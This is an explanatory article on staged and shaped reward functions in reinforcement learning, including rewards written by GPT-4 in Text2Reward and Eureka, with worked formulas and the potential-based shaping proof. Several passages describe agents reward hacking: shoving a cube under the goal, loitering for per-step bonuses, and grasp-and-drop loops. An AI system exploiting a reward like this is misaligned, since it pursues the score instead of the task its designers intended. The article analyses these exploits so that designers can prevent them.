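# Staged reward functions written by language models

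## What is a staged reward, and how does it differ from a single reward?

A staged reward is a rule for scoring a learning machine, and the rule changes as the machine completes each part of a task. To put a cube somewhere, for example, a robot arm has to reach the cube, grasp it and carry it, and a staged reward scores each of these parts by its own criteria. Roboticists have long written such rules by hand. Since 2023 they have also asked large language models to plan the stages and write the code.

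These rules are used in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. For a robot arm, the state might list the positions and speeds of the joints and the positions of the cube and the goal. The action might be seven numbers that shift the gripper, turn it, and open or close it. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a probability distribution over actions for each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to the end or to a step limit.

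Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, who had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots, used 0.95 with one learning algorithm and 0.85 with another. At 0.95, a point that arrives fifty steps from now counts for about 0.08 today. At 0.85 it counts for about 0.0003.

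Someone has to program these rewards, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, and that program is the reward function.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward function is sparse, giving 1 when the whole task succeeds and 0 at every other step. A sparse reward is easy to specify correctly because it scores only the outcome the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from. For example, an untrained robot arm moves more or less at random, so it almost never carries a cube to a point in mid-air. When every episode scores zero, the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another.

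A dense reward gives a graded score at every step, for example a higher one the nearer the gripper is to the cube. Adding such terms to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (He, Romero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) compares a sparse reward with a shaped one for training a simulated arm to pick up and place an object. The shaped reward had hand-set terms for approaching, grasping and transporting. The arm needed roughly 0.2 million steps to pass a success rate of about 0.9 under the shaped reward, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 million under the sparse one. These figures are read from learning curves over three runs, but the gap is too large to be explained by that imprecision. With an obstacle in the way, the arm still learned faster under the shaped reward, but both versions ended at a success rate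 of a little over 0.8.

The price is that a dense reward scores things nobody wants for their own sake. A gripper near a cube is of no use to anyone. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, describes a trade-off here: completion signals match the designer's intent but can be too rare to learn from, while shaping terms speed up learning and may bias the agent towards something else. (One family of shaping terms, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward in the example below does not belong to it.)

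### The Pick Cube reward

One of the tasks that Xie and colleagues set was Pick Cube: pick up a cube and move it to a goal position in space. GPT-4 wrote the following reward after seeing one expert-written reward for a similar task. Let d be the distance in metres from gripper to cube, e the distance from cube to goal, and g the grasp, which is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. The program first tests for success, meaning that the cube lies within 2 cm of the goal and the robot's joints are almost still. If the test passes, the score is 2.25. If it fails,

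score = [1 − tanh(5d)] + g × (0.25 + [1 − tanh(5e)])

less a penalty of at most 0.1 for large movements, which the sums below leave out. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the first bracket is worth 1 at the cube and almost nothing from half a metre away.

In a successful episode, the agent scores 1 − tanh(1.5), or about 0.1, when the gripper is 0.3 m from the cube, and 1 when the gripper reaches it. When the gripper closes on the cube with the goal still 0.3 m away, the agent keeps the 1 and gains 0.25 for the grasp and about 0.1 for placement, for a total of about 1.35. At success it scores 2.25. The agent receives these scores at every step, so an arm that stays beside the cube keeps receiving 1 per step, while an arm that has finished receives 2.25 per step.

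The program has two weaknesses. The first is that an arm that holds the cube at the goal but keeps moving already receives between 2.15 and 2.25, so the final instruction, to stop, adds very little reward. The expert's reward for this task makes that step much clearer. It gives 1 for the grasp, at most 3 just before success, and 5 for success. The small margin in the generated reward seems to have done no harm in practice, since Xie and colleagues list Pick Cube among the tasks where generated rewards led to a higher success rate than the expert's. The second weakness is that the formula gives no reward for closing the fingers until they have closed on the cube, so the agent has to find the grasp by exploring.

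The most important part of the formula is the multiplication by g, which means that moving the cube towards the goal earns nothing unless the gripper holds the cube. If the program added the placement term without that condition, and the goal were 0.1 m above the table, the arm could push the cube along the table until it lay directly under the goal. That would earn 1 for being at the cube and 0.54 for placement. The total of 1.54 is more than the 1.35 for holding the cube 0.3 m from the goal, and an agent that settled for it would be reward hacking. In the program GPT-4 wrote, pushing the cube there earns only 1, the same as touching the cube and doing nothing else.

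### Stages and sums

Without an expert's example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a different reward for the same task. In the same symbols it is

score = −0.3d − 0.5e + 0.2 × (1 if g = 1, otherwise −1)

again less a small penalty for large movements. This is a weighted sum. It mentions reaching, grasping and placing, just as the staged program does, and it even tests for the grasp. But it is a single reward, one undivided formula that applies throughout the task. Moving the cube a centimetre closer to the goal is worth the same whether the gripper holds the cube or knocks it along. In the staged program the grasp decides whether the placement term counts at all.

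The table gives the scores under four versions. In the first two rows the cube lies 0.3 m from the goal.

| Moment | GPT-4's staged program | Same program, placement paid without the grasp | GPT-4's weighted sum | Expert's staged program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 0.3 m from the cube | 0.095 | 0.190 | −0.44 | 0.095 |
| Gripper at the cube | 1.000 | 1.095 | −0.35 | 1.000 |
| Cube shoved under the goal, 0.1 m below it, no grasp | 1.000 | 1.538 | −0.25 | 1.000 |
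| Cube in the gripper, 0.3 m from the goal | 1.345 | 1.345 | 0.05 | 2.095 |
| Success | 2.250 | 2.250 | 0.20 | 5.000 |

The weighted sum correctly ranks the real grasp above the shove, because the grasp term differs by 0.4 between them, which outweighs the extra distance. But this order depends on the weights. If the weight on grasping were cut from 0.2 to 0.04, the shove would score higher. The structure of the staged program keeps the order right for any positive bonus the designer picks, because an arm at the cube can never earn more than 1 without a grasp and always earns more than 1 with one.

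*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) turns this into a rule that a state in a later stage should always score higher than a state in an earlier one. The simplest reward that follows this rule, which the paper calls semi-sparse, is the stage number k. The full reward is k + ⅓ tanh(D), where D is a learned measure of how promising the state is within stage k. The second term stays between −⅓ and ⅓, so the worst state in one stage still scores higher than the best state in the stage before it. Agents did much worse when the reward instead summed the learned terms of all the stages.

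Hand-written rewards follow the same rule in a different way. The pick-and-place reward in robosuite, a toolkit for simulating robot arms, gives up to 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping, 0.35 to 0.5 for lifting, 0.5 to 0.7 for hovering over the bin and 1 for success. Lifting counts only after a grasp, and hovering only after a lift. The agent gets only the largest of these amounts, so each stage's reward replaces the one before. The Pick Cube program is also staged, but it adds each later reward to the earlier ones.

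A staged reward therefore combines a reward for passing from one stage to the next with a graded reward for progress within a stage. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate signals. In Pick Cube, the 0.25 is the first kind and the two brackets are the second. The test that separates the stages, here the grasp, is called the completion condition.

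Researchers do not use the word "staged" consistently. He and colleagues apply it to their reward for approach, grasp and transport, but they write that reward as a sum of terms with fixed weights and state no condition that makes the transport term depend on a completed grasp. On the definition used here, it is closer to a single reward with several parts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that automated methods mostly produce weighted sums like this one, and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

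### Three forms of staging

The Pick Cube program defines its stages as conditions in one piece of code. At every step it determines the stage from the current state alone, so if the arm drops the cube, g falls to 0 and the score falls immediately. This is enough for picking up a cube, since the current state shows whether the gripper is holding it.

Some tasks depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent must fetch coffee and then bring it to an office, but the state records only the agent's position. The state at the office door is the same with or without the coffee, so a condition on the current state can't distinguish the two cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues handle this with a reward machine, which is a small set of task states with rules for moving between them. Their machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching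 the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task only if the machine is in that second state. Stepping on one of the building's decorations ends the task with no reward. The policy takes both the position and the machine's state as input, so the agent can act differently before and after it has the coffee. A reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state needs a machine with just one state, so the Pick Cube program is a one-state machine even though it contains conditions. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* applies the method to robot arms, where the machine gives the agent its current stage as well as dense rewards.

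The remaining form puts the stages in the training schedule instead of the reward. Each part of the task gets its own reward and its own training run, and something from one run carries over to the next. Skill chaining, for instance, joins several policies that are each good for a short stretch of the task. Work by He and colleagues trained an arm to reach, then to push, then to slide an object, each under a different reward, and copied only the first layer of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Because each run contains only one stage, its reward can be a plain single reward.

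### Staging by hand

People divided rewards into stages long before language models could do so, mostly because the alternatives failed on long tasks. Mu and colleagues explain that each stage is shorter than the whole task, which makes a useful graded score for it easier to obtain.

Getting the numbers right was the time-consuming part. Mu and colleagues examined the expert reward for opening a cabinet door in ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks. It has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable constants, and ManiSkill's developers told them it had taken over a month to write. The bonus for an open door, for example, had to account for another part of the reward. Until the door reaches its target angle, the program adds up to 1.5 to the score for the speed at which the door opens. Once the door is open, the robot should hold it still, so the speed reward has to stop. That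 alone would lower the score by up to 1.5 just as the agent succeeded, so the developers added 1.5 to the bonus to cancel the loss.

Single rewards also took work to design. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, among the teams asked how they had designed their rewards, all eight that described the process had started from a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work in which people struggled to tune as few as four weights, in worlds small enough to list every state in a table. Yang and colleagues describe hand-made dense rewards as brittle when the environment or the arrangement of objects changes.

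Defining the stages, by contrast, took little effort. For the cabinet door, Mu and colleagues needed seven lines for two yes-or-no tests of their own, which check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough.

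## When does paying for intermediate steps help an agent learn?

Writing the tests that separate two stages takes a few lines of code. Deciding how much reward to give for each stage is harder, because an agent learns to collect whatever reward is available, even if doing so doesn't finish the task. Theorists have studied this problem in mazes and corridors small enough to solve exactly. In those worlds, whether intermediate rewards help the agent learn depends heavily on whether it can collect the same reward twice.

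### Finding a reward by chance

Suppose a task takes 12 steps, and at each step only one of four actions is right. Only one of the 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences succeeds, so an agent that acts at random and is rewarded only at the end needs about 17 million attempts, on average, to get its first reward. If there is also a rewarded sub-goal after every fourth step, the agent reaches the first one after 4⁴ = 256 attempts on average. If it learns to repeat those four steps reliably, the next sub-goal takes another 256 attempts and so does the end, for a total of 768. For a 24-step task, the averages are about 280 trillion attempts without sub-goals and 1,536 with them.

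A robot arm's possible action sequences can't be counted, but the same arithmetic works with probabilities. If a gripper moving at random reaches the cube in one attempt out of 100, grasps it one time in 100 after reaching it, and places it one time in 100 after grasping it, then one random attempt in a million completes the task. With a reward at each stage, the agent needs about 300 attempts.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026), a paper on step-by-step reasoning in language models, proves a version of this for a standard learning algorithm. The agent has to choose correctly at every layer of a tree with H layers. The expected number of samples grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H if the agent is rewarded only at the end, and no faster than H log H if it is rewarded for each correct step. At 20 layers, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 52,000 and 60 samples.

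These calculations assume that there is only one way to succeed, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and gets most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the square of the initial distance from the target. In their formula, an agent that starts five target widths away takes several hundred times as long to learn as one that starts three widths away. The number of time steps made almost no difference, because many different series of moves end at the same point. A longer episode therefore doesn't make the target harder to hit, and only adds a short phase at the end of training in which the agent straightens its path.

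The model is artificial, since the agent commits to all its moves in advance and learns separate parameters for each time step. Still, it suggests that length makes a task harder only when each extra step is another chance to fail, as when a single slip drops the cube. A short task can be just as hard if the target is tiny. Sub-goals should help in both cases because they give the agent a closer target.

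An end-only reward is not always a severe handicap. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if a single well-chosen data distribution can cover everything that any policy might reach, a purpose-built algorithm needs at most about H times as many samples without step rewards, where H is the number of steps in an episode. It also constructs other problems in which learning without step rewards takes exponentially more samples. The gap measured in He and colleagues' pick-and-place experiment was modest.

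### What checkpoints save

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) measured how much intermediate rewards reduce computation, rather than the number of attempts. They used value iteration, which keeps a table of values estimating the discounted reward the agent can still collect from each state. All values start at zero. Each sweep resets every state's value to the highest available sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value, so a reward affects states one step further away with each sweep. If the only reward is B at the goal, then after k sweeps a state d steps from the goal has the value γᵈ⁻¹B when d is at most k, and zero otherwise.

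In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the start lies 8 steps from the goal. The start's value is zero for the first seven sweeps, so a greedy policy, which always moves towards the highest value, has no higher value to move towards. Zhai and colleagues then placed two rewarded checkpoints along the way. The checkpoints are one-way, meaning that the agent can visit each at most once per episode. For example, picking up a key is one-way if the agent can't put it down. With the checkpoints, three sweeps are enough, because the longest distance from one reward to the next is three steps.

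In the single-path setting, every route passes through all the checkpoints in the same order. Rewarding the checkpoints saves sweeps, and the greedy policy still takes the shortest route. In the multi-path setting, different routes pass through different checkpoints. Rewarding them also saves sweeps, as long as the intermediate and final rewards are suitably sized relative to each other, but the agent may take a longer route because that route has more checkpoints.

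The drop from 8 to 3 is much smaller than the counting argument implied, because value iteration updates every state in every sweep. That includes states the agent has never found, so the theorem doesn't account for the search needed to find them. The experiments include this search because they use Q-learning, which updates its table only from the agent's own experience. In a small maze with a single path, all 100 agents trained with checkpoint rewards could reach the goal after 36 episodes, compared with 10 of the 100 trained with the goal reward alone. In a maze with three routes behind locked doors, the figures after 80 episodes were again 100 and 10.

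Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for eating all the food and −10 if the ghost catches it. The table shows the share of games the agents won after a given number of training episodes.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
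| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards mostly sped up learning, since the agents without them had nearly caught up by 2,500 episodes. The survival reward did lasting harm, as agents learned to dodge the ghost and neglected the food until the ghost caught them. An agent can collect the reward for each pellet only once, because the pellet disappears when eaten, but it can collect the survival reward at every step it stays alive.

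In an even simpler example, without a ghost, the agent can stay at an intermediate state by walking into a wall, and it receives 100 each time it does. The goal gives 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000, while leaving for the goal brings at most 10. More training can't help, because staying is the best policy under this reward function. A state that gives b at every step is worth b/(1 − γ) to an agent that never leaves, so in this example an adjacent goal worth 10 is the better choice only if b is below 1.

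Zhai and colleagues point out that the reward for OpenAI's agents in the computer game Dota 2 fits this advice. The agents get 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower. They get 0.006 for collecting gold, which happens all the time.

The Pick Cube program from the previous section can have the same problem, since it gives its score at every step. With γ = 0.95, waiting beside the cube forever for 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Finishing is worth 45 if the episode continues and the agent keeps receiving 2.25 per step. If the simulator ended the episode at success, finishing would be worth only 2.25, and the agent would earn more by waiting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and a delayed finish.

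A one-time bonus removes this incentive, but it can still change the route an agent learns. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze where the shortest path takes 12 steps and a longer one takes 24. Each key and each opened door gave a reward of 2, and the longer path had more of both. When the reward for reaching the goal was 10, the agents settled on the 24-step path and collected 12 in intermediate rewards. When it was 1,000, they ended up close to the 12-step path.

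Discounting explains the difference. At γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 from 12 steps away and 0.9 from 24 steps away. Taking the shorter path therefore gains only 2.2, which is less than the rewards for the extra doors and keys. With a goal reward of 1,000, the gain is about 225.

### How large each sub-goal reward should be

Zhai and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same reward and found that their agents learned faster, but the agents could collect each reward only once. Equal rewards work less well when the agent can turn back. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) showed this in a corridor of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end, can step left or right, and finishes at the right end. The discount factor is 0.95.

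The goal-only reward gives 1 at the goal and −1 in every other state. The −1 penalty helps the agent explore. If all value estimates start at zero, the penalty lowers the estimates for states the agent has visited, so it moves on to states it hasn't. With no reward or penalty along the way, it would wander at random.

Sowerby and colleagues then made every third state a sub-goal, 19 in all, and gave each a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. The agent learned more slowly than it did with the goal-only reward.

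An agent that walks towards the goal receives −1, −1, −0.7 and so on, an average of −0.9 per step. An agent that steps back and forth between a sub-goal and its neighbour alternates between −1 and −0.7, an average of −0.85. So close to the start, stepping back and forth gives more reward per step than walking towards the goal. Walking to the goal is better overall only because the penalties stop at the distant end of the corridor.

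Suppose the sub-goals are states 3, 6 and so on up to 57. From the first sub-goal, walking straight to the goal is worth −17.03 and moving back and forth forever is worth −17.08. Under the goal-only reward, they are worth −18.81 and −20. Equal sub-goal rewards therefore shrink the advantage of walking to the goal from 1.19 to about 0.04. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, but to learn this the agent has to estimate the value of a goal 57 steps away very accurately.

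Sowerby and colleagues next used an optimisation program to set the 19 rewards, and the resulting amounts rise towards the goal. The agent learned significantly faster with these rewards than with equal ones. When each sub-goal is worth more than the one before, going forward looks better even to an agent that considers only the next few steps.

The subjective discount is the smallest discount factor γ at which a reward function still makes the intended policy the best one. It was 0.951 for the equal rewards, 0.924 for the goal-only reward and 0.823 for the rising rewards. Taking 1/(1 − γ) as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent has to look, these values correspond to about 20, 13 and 6 steps.

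Dense rewards, which are given in every state, don't guarantee fast learning. One carefully optimised set lowered the subjective discount to 0.213, but another set, in which the best action was barely better than the alternative, did much worse.

These results come from one corridor and a learner that stores its estimates in a table, but they fit how people design rewards for robots. The amounts in robosuite's pick-and-place reward rise from stage to stage, and so do the stage numbers that Mu and colleagues use.

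### Potential-based shaping

Tuning the sizes of rewards is one way to keep an agent from settling halfway. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy alone whatever the sizes. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which would normally be higher the closer the state is to success. A progress function can serve as the potential, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use one that a language model has written. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's basic reward plus

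F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. By the theorem, adding F does not change which policies are optimal.

To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

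The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that the second one contributes. The γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task continues indefinitely and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero because γ is less than 1. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect its starting state, so this subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. Optimal and near-optimal policies therefore remain so from any starting state.

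Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that other forms can still be safe under additional assumptions. For example, one method subtracts every bonus in full before the episode ends. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, uses it to build a dense reward, and proves that the best policy under this reward is also best under the original sparse one.

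### A grasp-and-drop loop

Suppose a gripper can pick up a cube or drop it in one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. One designer gives a reward of +1 for every grasp. Another sets the potential Φ to 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise.

| | Flat bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
| Drop | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted sum over the loop | 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 | 0.99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0 |

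The flat bonus adds 1 each time the agent grasps the cube. With a discount factor of 0.99 and two steps per round, grasping and dropping the cube forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. If placing the cube gives 10 and ends the episode, grasping it once and placing it can't give more than 11, so the agent learns to keep grasping and dropping it. Under potential-based shaping, this loop adds nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

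The sum is exactly zero because the loop starts from a state with zero potential. If the cube starts in the gripper, dropping it and picking it up again gives −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.0199. But holding the cube for two steps gives −0.01 each time, which also comes to −0.0199 after discounting. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps in a cycle can earn positive shaping reward, so it would be wrong to claim that a cycle earns none. The theorem rules out only that an agent gains an advantage by going round the cycle.

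Without the factor γ in the formula, the grasp gives 1, the drop gives −1, and the discounted sum over the loop is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The gain is small, but it means the proof no longer applies. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* lack this discount correction, so the paper does not claim that they preserve the best policy.

### Shaping as a head start

The theorem concerns which policy the agent should end up with, not how quickly the agent learns it. It holds even when the potential leads the agent in the wrong direction.

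The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, that this potential would give the best action in every state a shaped value of zero and every worse action a negative shaped value. The agent would then hardly have to look ahead. Nobody has the true values before training, but a designer can estimate them.

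Ng and colleagues defined a potential for a grid in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, with a penalty of 1 per step. Their potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to walk directly to the goal. For t = 40, it starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The designer only has to supply the order of the sub-goals and a rough estimate of the task's length.

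Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, shows precisely what an agent gains from a potential. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s. After each step it compares that estimate with the reward r just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, and it corrects a fraction of the error. With shaping, the error is

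r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the same as

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second line is the error of a learner that receives no shaping reward but whose estimates are all higher by Φ(s). This learner and the shaped one make the same corrections after the same experience, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for the actions available in a state. Adding Φ(s) to all of those estimates doesn't change the differences, so with these rules the two learners behave identically.

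For this kind of learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the initial value estimates. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the designer can write the potential Φ into the table at the start instead of changing the reward function. The equivalence also means that a bad potential slows learning, as bad initial estimates do. Wiewiora recalls earlier results that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need exponentially many steps to find the goal, whereas optimistic estimates keep the time polynomial when actions have predictable effects. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding that, for agents that mostly act greedily and sometimes at random, the speed of learning depends on how optimistic the initial estimates are compared with the potential.

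Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the true state values as its potential, and its learning speed still depended on its initial estimates of the actions' values. If these estimates start at zero, every untried action looks as good as the best one. If they start slightly lower, the best action stands out as soon as the agent has tried it.

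Adding a constant c to the potential also affects learning in practice, although in theory it changes every return by the same amount. It changes each step's reward by (γ − 1)c, so with γ = 0.99, a constant of 10 amounts to a penalty of 0.1 per step. Sowerby and colleagues found that step penalties help exploration, which may partly explain this.

Most proofs that shaping saves time apply to particular methods. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, combined shaped rewards with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and proved that certain choices of shaping reduce the number of samples an agent needs. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates the number of samples for a corridor with n₁ states on the goal's side of the start and n₂ on the other. With the task reward alone, the agent needs at least 2 to the power n₁, minus 1, samples on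 average. An exploration bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and a bonus plus shaping reduces it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. With 20 states on each side, these come to over a million, 840 and 42 samples. In this corridor, the exploration bonus accounts for most of the reduction, and shaping then helps the agent learn more from each discovery.

### Where the guarantee stops

Robots usually train in episodes that end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on the final state, and so on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential and γ is 0.99, the shaped reward is 109.9 for reaching the rewarded state and 990 for reaching the unrewarded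 one.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when time runs out, even if the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it. In a robot task where Φ is close to 1 just before success, the final step then brings a shaping reward of about −1. This doesn't single out finishing for a penalty, because an agent that holds the cube until time runs out loses its potential in the same way, and only the agent that finishes gets the success reward.

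Stages that depend on the past need some care as well. An agent that has fetched coffee should have a higher potential at the office door than one that hasn't, so the potential has to depend on the stage q as well as the state s. The cancellation in the proof still works if the program computes

γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

with the stage before and after each step. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on tasks written as logical formulas, uses this form. As with a reward machine, the policy should also receive q as an input.

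A program loses the guarantee if it gives each stage its own progress function and takes differences only within a stage. An agent could grasp a cube, collect 0.5 for carrying it halfway, drop it, push it back to where it started and begin again. Dropping the cube ends the carrying stage, so the program never subtracts the lost progress. If Φ is instead the number of finished stages plus the progress in the current one, the agent loses everything it gained since the grasp when it drops the cube.

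The potential can change during training. The formula then uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma warns about algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program recomputes only the second half of a stored difference with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both halves with the same potential avoids this, but the agent then faces a slightly different reward after each revision.

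Potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong basic reward, because it preserves the best policy under that reward. Suppose the success test for Pick Cube checked only the cube's horizontal distance to the goal. A cube on the table directly under the goal would pass. A potential that favours grasping and lifting might lead the agent to lift the cube early in training. But if shoving it there is quicker, shoving remains the best policy, and a successful learner will eventually find it. A shaping reward that isn't potential-based might keep the agent from shoving if its bonus for grasping were large enough.

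## How does a language model plan the stages and write them as one program?

A language model that can write code can draft a reward function, because a reward function is a short program and most of the quantities it uses already have names in the simulator. A researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and the simulator, the model writes the program, and the agent trains on the scores the program computes. Researchers usually do not call the model during training, because calling it at each of several million steps would be far too slow.

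Whether the program has stages depends heavily on the prompt. Early systems mostly left the structure to the model, which tended to write a sum of reward terms. Later systems prompt the model for a list of stages, a test for when each stage ends, and a separate reward formula for each stage. Some also set the numbers without the model.

### Eureka: a search over whole programs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code, but did not ask for stages. A script first cut the source code down to the parts that define the state and actions, so that it would fit into the prompt.

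The other instructions were generic. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) uses a similar prompt, which calls the model "a reward engineer". The prompt suggests squashing rewards into a fixed range, for example with an exponential, and giving each term its own temperature, a constant that sets how steeply the term changes. The program must return the total reward and a list of its parts, and may use only variables that exist in the simulator. These instructions cover scaling and formatting, not the order of the robot's actions.

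Eureka generates 16 programs at once because some of them crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. If each program had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only once in 65,536 attempts on average. Eureka trains a separate policy with each working program and scores that policy with the benchmark's own metric, such as the success rate.

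GPT-4 then receives the best program and what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, a list of the values that each part of the reward took at several points during training. If one part hardly changed, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs five times, so one search covers 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. When they left out the reflection and gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

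One of Eureka's examples, for a robot hand that has to turn an object, illustrates the edits. The first version added the raw distance between the fingertips and the object to a term for the object's orientation. The sign is backwards, since this gives more reward the farther away the fingers are. In the revised version, the distance term shrinks as the fingers move away, the orientation term is steeper, and there is a new penalty for spinning above a speed limit. The penalty is odd too, because it is largest just above the limit and almost disappears at higher speeds. Eureka selects programs by the policies they produce, so it can select a program even if one of its lines makes little sense.

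The final program multiplies these three terms by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and adds them into a single reward. GPT-4 could write conditions, but the prompt didn't require any. For the hardest task, spinning a pen, Ma and colleagues divided the training themselves. The simulated hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then trained on the spinning sequence with the same reward.

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from rewards written by people, and Eureka improved even the poor ones. They guess that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. Language models seem to have the same weakness. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the researchers deliberately used a generated reward for a walking robot without revising it. The model had picked the right three quantities, which were forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But its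 formula penalized speeds above 1 m/s and torso heights above 1.2 m, both of which the task allows, and on balance it rewarded the robot for not walking. Stages can make combining variables easier because each formula has to cover only one part of the task.

### What Text2Reward puts in the prompt

Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 much more guidance. Their prompt for robot-arm tasks contains, in this order:

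- the type of robot and the format of its actions;
- the usual ingredients of such a reward, which are the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a penalty for large movements, and any extra constraints that the task implies;
- a description of the environment in the form of Python classes, with a comment on each variable;
- some background knowledge, including functions for calculating with rotations and the hint that "a staged reward could make the training more stable";
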